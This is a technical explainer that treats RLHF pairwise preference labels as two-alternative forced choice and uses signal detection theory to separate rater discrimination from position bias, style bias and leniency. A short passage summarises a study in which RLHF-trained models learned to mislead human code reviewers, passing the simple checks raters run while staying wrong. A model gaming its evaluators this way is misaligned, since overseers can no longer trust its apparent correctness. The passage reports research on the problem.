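# Pairwise preference labels as two-alternative forced choice: measuring rater discrimination, bias and leniency with signal detection theory

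## Comparison labels and the idea of signal detection

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. Usually, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses one, and the record of that choice is called a comparison label. Developers collect thousands of these labels, train a reward model to predict the choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model can therefore learn whatever the raters favour, including their mistakes.

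Psychologists have used similar comparison tasks since the nineteenth century. In two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), an observer is given two items and must pick the one that contains a target. Gustav Fechner reasoned from people's comparisons of small weights in 1860, and Louis Thurstone applied that reasoning in 1927 to preferences, where no scale or ruler can check the answer. Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, added a way to separate how well an observer tells two things apart from how inclined the observer is to give a particular response. This separation is useful to developers who collect comparison labels, because the labels mix the rater's ability to spot the better answer with a fondness for long answers, habits about which slot to pick, and noise.

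### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a developer samples two responses from a language model to the prompt "Is 221 a prime number?" Response A is "No, 221 = 13 × 17." Response B is a tidy list showing that 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 do not divide 221, followed by the wrong conclusion that 221 is prime. The list omits 13. A rater sees both responses and picks one.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected preference labels. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, saw two possible responses at each turn, and chose one to continue with. They could also mark how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped every comparison marked with the weakest strength and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight, so ties never reached the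 training data. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected more comparisons per prompt by having raters rank four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons.

The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Training pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. If the two scores differ by Δ, the model's predicted probability that a rater picks the higher-scoring response is 1/(1 + e^−Δ), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when they differ by one. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding ten points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, shifting the scores so that responses written by their own labelers averaged zero. A reinforcement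 learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

### Judging one answer at a time

Signal detection theory is easiest to follow for single-answer judgments, where the rater sees one response and approves or rejects it. Psychophysicists call this a yes/no task. The theory assumes that reading a response gives the rater an impression of how good or correct it is, and that this impression amounts to a single noisy quantity, the evidence. Correct responses produce more evidence on average than incorrect ones, but the amount varies because raters skim, tire and know some subjects better than others, and because some wrong answers look very good. If the evidence from correct and incorrect responses is plotted as two bell curves, the curves overlap.

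The rater sets a criterion on this axis and approves any response that falls above it. Because right and wrong answers overlap on the axis, any criterion produces some errors. A high criterion excludes most wrong answers but also many right ones, while a low criterion lets through nearly all the right answers but also many wrong ones. Leniency here means readiness to approve single responses, whether right or wrong, so a rater with a low criterion is lenient.

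The measure of sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in units of the evidence's standard deviation. Both d′ and the criterion are calculated from two observed rates: H, the share of correct responses that the rater approves, and F, the share of incorrect responses that the rater approves. The function z, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution Φ, converts a proportion into standard deviation units. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the criterion, measured from the midpoint between the two curves, is C = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

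Suppose two raters each judge a batch in which half the responses are correct.

| | Approves correct responses | Approves incorrect responses | d′ | Criterion C | Judgments that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
| Rater 2 | 93% | 69% | 1.0 | −1.0 | 62% |

Rater 2 approves more than twice as many wrong answers as Rater 1 and gets fewer judgments right overall, yet the two discriminate equally well. They differ because Rater 2's criterion is one standard deviation lower. Raters can also have the same percent correct but discriminate differently. *Sensitivity and Bias*, a teaching handout by Georgeson from the University of Birmingham, gives an imaginary example in which doctors and a machine both classify 80% of X-ray plates correctly. The doctors are right equally often on plates with and without tumours, which gives a d′ of 1.68. The machine catches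 98% of tumours but has a 38% false alarm rate, which gives a d′ of 2.36.

A low criterion can be reasonable. In the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives the ideal observer's criterion from how common each kind of item is and how harmful each kind of error is. A rater who knows that nine in ten responses are correct has good reason to approve on weak evidence, unless wrong approvals are very harmful. Landy reports that people tend to move their criterion in the right direction when these conditions change, but less far than the ideal observer would. The formulas above assume normal curves with equal spread, an assumption that real observers sometimes violate.

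People worry that RLHF will lead raters to approve wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave student programmers ten minutes per program to decide whether model-written code was correct, and let them run their own tests. The students judged one program at a time, and the researchers checked their verdicts against a full suite of tests. After RLHF, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the students' approval rate for wrong programs (F) rose by 18.3 points. On its own, a rise in F could come from a lower criterion or from wrong programs that look more like right ones. The students did not know which model had written a program, so a change in the programs is the more likely explanation. The RLHF training had optimised the model to pass only the two simplest tests for each problem, as a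 stand-in for the checks that students tend to run.

### Two answers side by side

In a 2AFC trial the observer has two pieces of evidence, one from each item. In the standard account, the difference model, the observer subtracts one from the other and chooses by the sign of the result. This account has no criterion for approval, since the observer never has to decide whether either item is good enough. Having evidence from both items also makes discrimination easier, because for the same underlying d′, the two possible arrangements of the pair lie √2 times as far apart as the two curves in the single-answer task.

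The RLHF comparison fits this description closely. The two responses are the two items, the correct response is the target, the positions on the screen correspond to the first and second intervals, and the rater is the observer. In the example of 221, the rater chooses correctly whenever the terse factorisation makes a stronger impression on them than the tidy list. The label is the same whether the rater thought both responses were excellent and A slightly better, or both were poor and A slightly less so.

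Landy notes that observers in a 2AFC task can favour one interval, and that the data often show them doing so, although psychophysicists often call the task "bias-free" because nobody can lean towards saying yes. The counterpart in RLHF is position bias, a tendency to choose the first or second response regardless of its content. A task with two response options is not necessarily 2AFC. In Georgeson's example, an observer watches one set of dots and reports whether it moves left or right, which is a yes/no task because only one stimulus appears. Similarly, in the other half of the study by Wen and colleagues, raters picked which of two answer options to a reading question was correct, but saw only one model response, which argued for one option. That task is closer to judging a single answer than to comparing two.

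### Mixed pairs, and pairs with no right choice

A psychophysicist builds each trial so that exactly one item contains the target, whereas an RLHF developer samples two responses without controlling whether either is correct. If the prompt has a correct answer, the pair may be mixed (one correct response and one incorrect), both correct, or both wrong.

Choice accuracy for correctness is defined only on mixed pairs, where one response is correct and the other is wrong. If both responses factor 221 correctly, a rater can prefer the friendlier or the shorter one without making an error. If both call 221 prime, either choice rewards a wrong answer. The rater still has to choose, and the reward model learns from that label as it does from any other.

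The share of mixed pairs depends on the model. If each response is correct with probability p, independently of the other, the share is 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for a model that is right half the time, 18% for one that is right 90% of the time, and about 4% for one that is right 98% of the time. Real models fail much more often on some prompts than on others, which lowers the share further. Better models therefore produce fewer comparisons that can show whether raters recognise correctness.

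Signal detection analysis also requires someone to know the correct answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of the prompts their customers sent, against about 57% for open-ended generation and brainstorming, where there is often no correct answer. Some developers avoid the problem by building pairs with a known answer. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a course lecture on RLHF, describes mathematics data that automatically pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one, so the label needs no rater. A human audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) instead gave annotators the reference answer, told them to put correctness first, and allowed them to answer "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". That design should yield dependable labels, but it cannot measure how well raters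 discriminate without the answer.

A rater's choices between equally good answers still tell us something about the rater. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a study of AI models used as judges, separates pairs of equal quality from pairs built so that one answer is better. It shows the judge each equal pair in both orders. A judge that picks the same text both times has a stable taste for something in it, while one that picks the same position both times has a position bias.

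Agreement is the proportion of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. It can be calculated for every kind of pair, which may be why developers report it so often. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among their training labelers, and Bai and colleagues found about 63% between Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers. Neither figure measures accuracy, because two raters who both like tidy lists can both choose a neatly formatted response with a wrong answer.

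### "Which is correct?" and "which do you prefer?"

Even on a mixed pair with a known answer, the rater may be answering a different question, because most RLHF instructions ask for preference. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers for the "more helpful and honest" response and told them that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking the links. Ouyang and colleagues told the labelers of their training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness, then reversed the order for the final evaluation, so the two sets of labels measured different things. In the data collection for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants still chose the answer they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

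Developers have good reasons to ask raters which response they prefer. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, as with two poems about a goldfish. But the labels are harder to interpret if someone later scores them against correctness. A rater who knows that 221 = 13 × 17 may still prefer a wrong answer that shows its working, and that label counts as an error. The resulting d′ depends on both what the rater can tell apart and what the rater cares about, so a low value does not show which is responsible.

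Experts' preferences also depend on more than accuracy and safety. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 blinded choices between medical answers by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received failing accuracy ratings 18.4% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, the second least preferred, received none. The models did not all face the same cases, so these figures cannot be used to rank them for safety, and the least preferred model, GPT-4o, also failed often on accuracy. The choices themselves allow a more direct comparison. Response length, together with ratings of clarity and completeness, accounted for slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than accuracy and harmlessness did.

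### Four claims about comparison labels

Treating the RLHF comparison as 2AFC commits one to four claims, and they do not all rest on the same assumptions.

1. Choice accuracy on mixed pairs converts to d′, so long as raters behave roughly as the difference model describes.
2. An analyst can separate position bias from d′ by looking at how often the rater chooses correctly when the correct response is in the first slot and when it is in the second.
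3. An analyst can separate style bias, a pull towards length, formatting, fluency or confident tone that does not track quality, only under certain designs, because style belongs to the response and moves with it when the slots swap. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers had annotators judge 300 comparisons again with the length order reversed, and estimated, under an assumption about how length acts, that about 66% of the annotators' advantage over chance went with length.
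4. Nobody can recover a rater's leniency from comparison labels alone, since extra generosity towards both responses cancels when the rater compares them.

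## Converting choice accuracy to d′

The formula for converting choice accuracy to d′ applies to mixed pairs judged by a rater with no position bias. A rater who leans towards one slot chooses correctly less often than their discrimination allows, so the formula underestimates their d′.

### From two pieces of evidence to one formula

If evidence is measured in units of its standard deviation and the average for incorrect responses is set at 0, the average for correct responses is d′. The evidence for any one response varies around its average with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1.

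Under the difference model, the rater picks whichever response has more evidence. On a mixed pair, that choice is right when the evidence for the correct response minus the evidence for the incorrect one is above zero. This difference has mean d′. Its variance is 2, because the evidence for each response has variance 1 and the variances of independent quantities add even when one is subtracted from the other, so its standard deviation is √2.

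If the evidence follows normal curves, so does the difference, and a normal quantity with mean d′ and standard deviation √2 is positive with probability Φ(d′/√2). That gives both directions of the conversion:

accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

d′ = √2 · z(accuracy)

For a rater who chooses correctly on 70% of mixed pairs, z(0.70) is 0.524, and multiplying by 1.414 gives a d′ of 0.74.

| Choice accuracy on mixed pairs | d′ | Standard error of d′ with 400 pairs | Accuracy of the same rater on single answers |
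|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 54% |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 65% | 0.54 | 0.09 | 61% |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.09 | 64% |
| 75% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 68% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 0.10 | 72% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 0.12 | 82% |

The last column assumes that half the single answers are correct and that the rater's criterion is midway between the two curves, in which case accuracy is Φ(d′/2). A rater who gets 80% of comparisons right would, at the same d′, get only 72% of single-answer judgments right.

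A given gain in accuracy corresponds to a larger gain in d′ when accuracy is already high. Moving from 55% to 60% adds 0.18 to d′, while moving from 80% to 90%, a step twice as large, adds 0.62, more than three times as much. Near the ceiling, removing the few remaining errors takes a large gain in discrimination. Agreement between raters is not accuracy, so it doesn't belong in the first column.

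### Where the √2 goes missing

Textbooks often write the 2AFC formula differently. Georgeson gives d′ = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2. For comparison labels, H is the proportion of pairs on which the rater picks the first slot when the correct response is there, and F is the proportion on which the rater picks the first slot when the correct response is in the second. Without position bias, the rater is right equally often in both arrangements, so z(F) = −z(H). The formula then becomes 2z(H)/√2 = √2·z(H), the same as before.

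Georgeson's version divides by √2 and the z(accuracy) version multiplies by it, and it is easy to drop the factor from either. For a rater with 70% accuracy, the correct d′ is 0.74. Dropping the factor from Georgeson's version treats the comparison as a single-answer judgment and gives 1.05, while dropping it from the z(accuracy) version gives 0.52. All three values could be published as d′.

Some models omit the √2 because they use a different unit. *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (2014) models graders who rank pairs of student work, and gives each item's perceived value a variance of one half. The difference then has a variance of 1, so the probability of a choice is Φ of the gap in quality. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) also writes its choice probability without √2. Both conventions are valid, but their values aren't interchangeable. A gap of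 1 in the peer-grading model means that graders pick the better item 84% of the time, whereas a d′ of 1 means 76%. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by keeping both items' standard deviations in the formula, as Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)). Before comparing d′ values from two papers, it is worth recomputing both from the reported accuracies.

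### How precise the estimate is

An accuracy p measured on n independent pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To carry that uncertainty over to d′, divide by φ(z(p)), the height of the normal curve at the point z(p), and multiply by √2:

standard error of d′ = √2 · √(p(1 − p)/n) / φ(z(p))

For 70% accuracy on 400 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.0229, and the height of the standard normal curve at z(0.70) is 0.348. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by √2 gives a standard error of 0.093 for d′. The estimate of d′ is 0.74, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.92.

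That is a wide interval. If two groups of raters each label 400 mixed pairs and score 70% and 75%, their d′ values differ by 0.21, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.13, so chance could easily account for it. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 takes about 1,300 mixed pairs. If the model answers correctly 90% of the time, at most 18% of prompts yield mixed pairs, so the developer has to collect more than 7,000 comparisons to get that many.

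The formula also treats every pair as an independent trial, which is often false in RLHF data. When a labeler ranks nine responses, one badly misjudged response can make up to eight of the resulting comparisons wrong. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a medical example of how much this dependence can increase the standard error. One reader rated 109 CT images, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale of suspicion. Pairing every abnormal image with every normal one gives 2,958 comparisons, and the ratings put 89.3% of them in the right order (counting ties as half). If the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be about 0.6 percentage points. The formula they used, which allows for the reuse of images, gives 3.2 points.

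In a small sample, a rater may get every pair right, and z is infinite at 100% accuracy. So analysts usually add half a trial to the right count and half to the wrong count, which turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21 and gives a d′ of 2.80. That value depends a lot on the adjustment. Miller (1996) tabulated the behaviour of d′ estimates in *The sampling distribution of d'* and found them biased upwards or downwards, depending on the sample size, the true value and the convention for handling undefined cases. The standard approximation for their variance was also poor in some cases.

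### Green's area theorem

The derivation assumed normal curves with equal spread, and nobody has shown that impressions of chatbot answers follow them. In 1964 the psychologist David Green proved, without either assumption, that the proportion of correct choices an unbiased rater makes in 2AFC equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for single-answer judgments. This curve plots the approval rate for correct responses (H) against the approval rate for incorrect ones (F) as the criterion moves from so strict that the rater approves nothing to so lenient that the rater approves everything.

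Lowering the criterion one response at a time shows why. Whenever it passes an incorrect response, the curve takes a step to the right. The height of the curve at that step is the share of correct responses already above the criterion, which is the share that would beat this incorrect response in a comparison. The area under the curve is the average of these heights, so it equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct response beats a randomly drawn incorrect one. Hanley and McNeil's 89.3% is therefore both the reader's accuracy on all the reconstructed pairs and the area under the reader's ROC curve when straight lines join the points. A smooth curve based on normal distributions had an area of 91.1%, slightly more because five rating categories are coarse.

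Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, describe researchers' desire for a measure free of distributional assumptions that needs less data. A single-answer experiment with one criterion yields just one point on the ROC curve, and in 1964 Pollack and Norman proposed estimating the whole area under the curve from that point by drawing triangles. Between 1970 and 1994, 403 articles cited the three main papers on their measure and its relatives. In a sample of 40 of those articles, 28 had applied the measures to data, and nearly nine in ten of these gave freedom from distributional assumptions as the reason. Macmillan and Creelman showed that this belief was mistaken, since the estimated area matches logistic evidence distributions when discrimination is poor and rectangular ones when it is good. Comparison labels have an advantage because accuracy on mixed pairs estimates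 the area directly, and assumptions are needed only to convert that accuracy to d′.

### Without normal curves or equal spread

The conversion assumes only that some stretching of the evidence axis would make both curves normal with equal spread, so evidence needn't be normal on any particular scale. Macmillan and Creelman ask their readers to imagine the axis drawn on a rubber sheet. Stretching the sheet unevenly distorts both curves, but every response above the criterion stays above it, so H and F don't change. The outcome of an unbiased comparison doesn't change either, because the response with more evidence still has more.

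Equal spread matters more. If both curves are normal but differ in width, √2·z(accuracy) is still a meaningful distance, equal to the gap between the two averages divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. But the same choice rate can then correspond to different absolute distances, as Thurstone pointed out in 1927. His *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens that observers judge for excellence, where B has 1.5 times the spread of A, and C has 1.5 times the spread of B. The average of B lies one A-sized standard deviation above the average of A, and the average of C lies one B-sized standard deviation above the average of B. Observers prefer B to A in 71% of judgments and C to B in the same percentage, although the second distance is 1.5 times the first.

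Unequal spread can also make d′ differ between comparisons and single-answer judgments. Suppose that the standard deviation of wrong answers is 1.5 times that of right answers, since some wrong answers are absurd and others very well disguised, and that the averages differ by one standard deviation of the right answers. Comparisons are again 71% correct, and the formula gives a d′ of 0.78. When judging single answers, a lenient rater with a criterion at the average wrong answer approves 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.0. A strict rater with a criterion at the average right answer approves 50% and 25%, for a d′ of 0.67, even though both raters have the same evidence. If a developer finds that the two tasks give different values of d′, unequal spread is one possible explanation, and it doesn't imply an error.

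### Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley–Terry model

Signal detection theory borrowed the difference model's arithmetic from Thurstone. His law of comparative judgment, as he wrote it out in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of two items on a psychological scale, x₁₂ is z of the proportion of judgments that favour item 1, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the two impressions, and r is the correlation between them within a single judgment. Thurstone's Case V is a simplification that sets the spreads equal and the correlation to zero, which leaves S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂·σ√2. With σ as the unit, this is d′ = √2·z(accuracy). Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* offers a criterion for deciding between Case V and Case III, which lets the spreads differ.

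Reward models for RLHF use a formula closely related to the d′ conversion. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), derives the standard reward model from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a positive strength and wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to a score gives the reward model's choice probability, 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two scores. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) notes that Ernst Zermelo proposed the same model in 1929, before Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry popularised it in the 1950s.

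Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry differ only in the shape of the noise. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) places both in one family, in which the judge perceives each item's value with random error and picks the one that seems higher. The result is Thurstone's model if the errors are normal and Bradley–Terry if they follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. Gumbel errors lead to Bradley–Terry because the difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic curve, which resembles the normal but has heavier tails.

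A reward gap can therefore be converted to d′ through the choice probability it predicts. A gap of 1 predicts a choice rate of 73%, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.87. A gap of 2 predicts a choice rate of 88%, or a d′ of 1.67.

For preference rates in the middle of the range, it hardly matters whether one uses Bradley–Terry or Thurstone's Case V. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which presents statistical software for comparison data, prefers Bradley–Terry partly because it is easier to compute, and reports that the two models give nearly identical estimates. The psychologist John Swets found that ordinary amounts of data cannot distinguish the ROC curve implied by d′ from the one implied by logistic measures. The models' predictions differ more on lopsided comparisons. If raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that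 C will beat A about once in 82 comparisons, and Case V predicts about once in 193. Few developers collect enough labels on such one-sided pairs to tell which prediction is right.

A reward gap still differs from d′ because it compares two particular responses, each of which has its own fixed score under Bradley–Terry. In signal detection theory, d′ measures the separation between the groups of correct and incorrect responses, and variation among correct responses counts as part of the noise. The unit of reward also depends on the raters. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as the special case in which the score difference follows a logistic distribution with a scale of exactly one. Because that scale is fixed, a reward model trained on careless raters' choices fits smaller score gaps rather than a larger noise scale.

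### Pooling easy and hard pairs

Suppose a rater labels a batch in which half the mixed pairs are impossible for the rater to tell apart (d′ of 0) and half are fairly easy (d′ of 2). The rater gets 50% of the hard pairs right by guessing and Φ(2/√2), or 92%, of the easy ones. Overall accuracy is 71%, which the formula converts to a d′ of 0.79, although the average d′ in the batch is 1. The estimate is too low because accuracy levels off near 100%, so the easy pairs don't raise overall accuracy enough to offset the hard ones. Even if the rater never missed an easy pair, overall accuracy would be 75% and the estimated d′ would be only 0.95.

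A d′ of 0.79 is a defensible description of the whole batch, since uniform pairs with that d′ would yield the same accuracy. It becomes misleading in comparisons. A rater with a d′ of 0.8 on every pair of a uniform batch would score 71.4%, slightly better than the rater above, whose average d′ is 1. If one vendor's raters receive mostly middling pairs and another's receive a mixture of trivial and impossible ones, their apparent d′ values will differ even when the raters are equally good. Splitting the pairs by difficulty before converting helps, provided that the analyst judges difficulty from something other than the same raters' errors and that no group becomes too small.

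Pooling raters has the same effect if one of them guesses while another discriminates well. Thurstone pooled observers in the 1920s, when he applied Case V to a group in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, using a single proportion for all of them. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) had to pool participants in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, because their experiment could surprise each person only once. They showed people an unexpected red line during another task, asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and then asked everyone which side the line had been on. Among those who said they had noticed nothing, 63.6% picked the correct side. The researchers treated these people as one "super subject" and reported a d′ of 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.85.

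That figure fits a group in which everybody had a faint impression of the line as well as it fits one in which 27% of people knew exactly where the line was and everyone else guessed. Nartker and colleagues recognised the problem, and in a further experiment used confidence ratings to separate people who were sure they had seen nothing from those who were less sure. The people who were sure still performed above chance, which makes it less likely that a few hesitant people produced the whole effect, though it doesn't show that everyone in the group had some sensitivity.

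An RLHF developer with reliable rater identifiers can estimate each rater's accuracy separately. The heterogeneous Thurstone model in *Rank Aggregation* gives each rater an accuracy parameter that multiplies the score difference, so a rater with a parameter near zero is guessing and has little effect on the estimated scores. But according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), analysts typically have the prompt, the responses and the label, and cannot count on knowing who produced the label. Without identifiers, the usual approach treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference, and a d′ computed from the data describes a mixture of raters in unknown proportions.

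### Correlated evidence

The derivation's variance of 2 assumes that the noise in the two responses is independent. Thurstone's law allows for dependence by including the correlation r. When both standard deviations are 1, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − r). If d′ is 1 and r is 0.5, that variance is 1, so accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%, and the formula returns 1.41. In general, the formula returns d′/√(1 − r), which is twice the true value when r is 0.75 and too low when r is negative.

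Two responses to one prompt are likely to produce positively correlated evidence. They usually come from the same model and share its vocabulary, layout and style of explanation. They also share a subject, so a rater who finds number theory impressive will be impressed by both answers about 221. The rater's alertness at that moment affects both too. These shared effects cancel out when the rater compares the two responses, but not when the rater sees one alone, so a wrong answer on an impressive subject can then have more evidence than a right answer on a dull one. Other effects could reduce the correlation. For example, if reading one response closely leaves the rater with less patience for the other, whatever raises the evidence for one may lower it for the other.

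Green's theorem has the same problem. The area under the ROC curve equals accuracy on pairs drawn at random, which match a right answer to one prompt with a wrong answer to another, whereas RLHF pairs contain two answers to the same prompt. Positive correlation therefore makes comparison accuracy higher than the area that the same raters would produce on single answers. The extra accuracy is real and is a good reason to collect comparisons, but a developer who takes 84% accuracy on comparisons as evidence that raters could vet answers one at a time would overestimate them.

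Pooling lowers the apparent d′ and positive correlation raises it, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show how much of either is present. A choice accuracy of 76% is equally consistent with a rater who has a d′ of 1 and independent evidence and one who has a d′ of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.5. On single answers with a midpoint criterion, the first rater would be right 69% of the time and the second 64%, so a developer also needs single-answer judgments to tell them apart.

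## Position bias and style bias in the forced-choice model

UNSW's *Alternative designs* explains that a 2AFC task needs no criterion, so an observer's accuracy can serve as the measure of sensitivity. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) reports that most laboratories prefer forced choice to yes/no tasks because they worry about the criterion, even though forced choice needs more trials to reach the same precision. But a rater can still favour one slot or one writing style, and then converting accuracy to d′ gives the wrong value.

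### A lean towards one slot

A rater with a position bias acts as though the response in the favoured slot came with some extra evidence. Let k be the extra evidence for the first slot, in standard deviations of the evidence, so that the rater picks the first response whenever its evidence plus k exceeds the evidence for the second. The difference between the two then averages d′ + k when the correct response is first and −d′ + k when it is second. Its standard deviation is √2 either way, as it was without the bias. With H and F again as the rates of choosing the first slot when the correct response is first and when it is second,

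H = Φ((d′ + k)/√2)

F = Φ((−d′ + k)/√2)

Taking z of both rates and subtracting eliminates k, which gives the formula in Georgeson's handout. Adding them eliminates d′ and leaves the position bias:

d′ = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2

b = [z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here b equals k/√2, which is the lean in standard deviations of the difference. Φ(b) is the probability that the rater picks the first slot when the two responses are equally good.

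| Rater | H | F | Accuracy in random order | d′ from accuracy | d′ from H and F | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild lean | 0.80 | 0.40 | 70.0% | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Strong lean | 0.95 | 0.60 | 67.5% | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

For the rater with the mild lean, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.09/√2, or 0.77. This rater is right on 80% of pairs with the correct response first and 60% of the others, or 70% overall. Converting that overall accuracy to d′ gives 0.74. The difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the standard error of 0.09 with 400 pairs, so a lean of this size has little effect on the estimate.

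The strong lean distorts the accuracy-based estimate far more. With z(0.95) at 1.64 and z(0.60) at 0.25, d′ is 0.98, but accuracy gives 0.64, about a third too low. For this rater, being in the first slot counts for 1.34 standard deviations of evidence, more than being correct does, so the rater picks the first response 60% of the time even when it is wrong. A developer who compared the two raters on accuracy would also rank them in the wrong order, because the rater with the strong lean discriminates better but has lower accuracy.

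As with the mixture of easy and hard pairs, the loss arises because accuracy levels off near 100%. Without a lean, a rater with a d′ of 0.98 would be right on about 76% of mixed pairs. The strong lean adds 19 points when the correct response comes first and subtracts 36 when it comes second, so accuracy falls overall when the order is random.

### What random order does and does not fix

If the correct response came first in 80% of pairs, the rater with the strong lean would be right 84% of the time, and the conversion would give a d′ of 1.41. If it came first in only 20% of pairs, accuracy would be 51% and the apparent d′ 0.04. Random order prevents errors like these because the lean then favours the correct response as often as the wrong one. It also removes one reason for raters to lean. Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues point out in *Distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects in multialternative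 detection tasks* that observers who see a target more often in one location can develop a bias towards that location within a few trials.

Position bias still lowers measured accuracy when the order is random. It also shrinks the score gap that a reward model learns, because the model's input doesn't include which slot each response was in. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on labels from the rater with the strong lean would fit a score gap of about 0.73 between correct and incorrect responses, compared with about 1.13 if the same rater had no lean. The labels still favor the correct response on average, but each one carries less information about correctness.

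The correction needs only a record of which slot each response occupied. It makes the estimate of d′ somewhat less precise, since the analyst now estimates two rates from the same data. With 200 pairs in each order, the standard error of d′ for the rater with the strong lean is 0.12 when estimated from H and F and 0.09 when estimated from accuracy. The correction is still worthwhile here because the estimate from accuracy is off by 0.34.

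### Leans that cancel each other

The formulas give correct values of d′ and b from H and F for one rater, or for a group whose members all lean the same way. Suppose half of a developer's raters have the strong lean towards the first slot and the other half have an equally strong lean towards the second. Together they choose the first slot on 67.5% of pairs where it holds the correct response and on 32.5% of the others. The formulas then give a b of zero and a d′ of 0.64, although every rater has a d′ of 0.98 and a strong bias.

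Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, describe a similar failure in AI models. They gave nine models 18 workplace and value dilemmas with no right answer, and showed each pair of options in both orders. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 draws under each ordering, so its average preference was exactly 50%, the same as for a model with no inclination towards either option. They recommend reporting how often the chosen position stays the same when the order changes. Measuring this in human raters requires showing the same person a pair twice, once in each order, far enough apart that the person won't repeat a remembered choice.

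Recorded votes seldom allow such a check. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a platform run by the French government where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The first model won 49.94% of the time, which rules out any sizeable position bias shared by voters. Individual voters could still have opposite biases that cancel out, but the data contain no user identifiers, so this cannot be checked.

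### A pull that moves with the response

Style bias works like position bias, except that the extra evidence belongs to a response and stays with it when the slots swap. A rater with a d′ of 1 and no position bias is right 76% of the time when neither response has formatting. Suppose that one response in every mixed pair has headings and bold text, which add 0.7 standard deviations of evidence for this rater. If the wrong response has the formatting, the average difference in favour of the correct one shrinks to 0.3 and accuracy falls to Φ(0.3/√2), or 58%. If the correct response has it, the difference grows to 1.7 and accuracy rises to 89%.

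What the analyst measures depends on how often the formatting falls on the correct side.

| Share of mixed pairs in which the correct response has the formatting | Accuracy | Apparent d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.89 |
| 80% | 83% | 1.32 |
| 100% | 89% | 1.70 |

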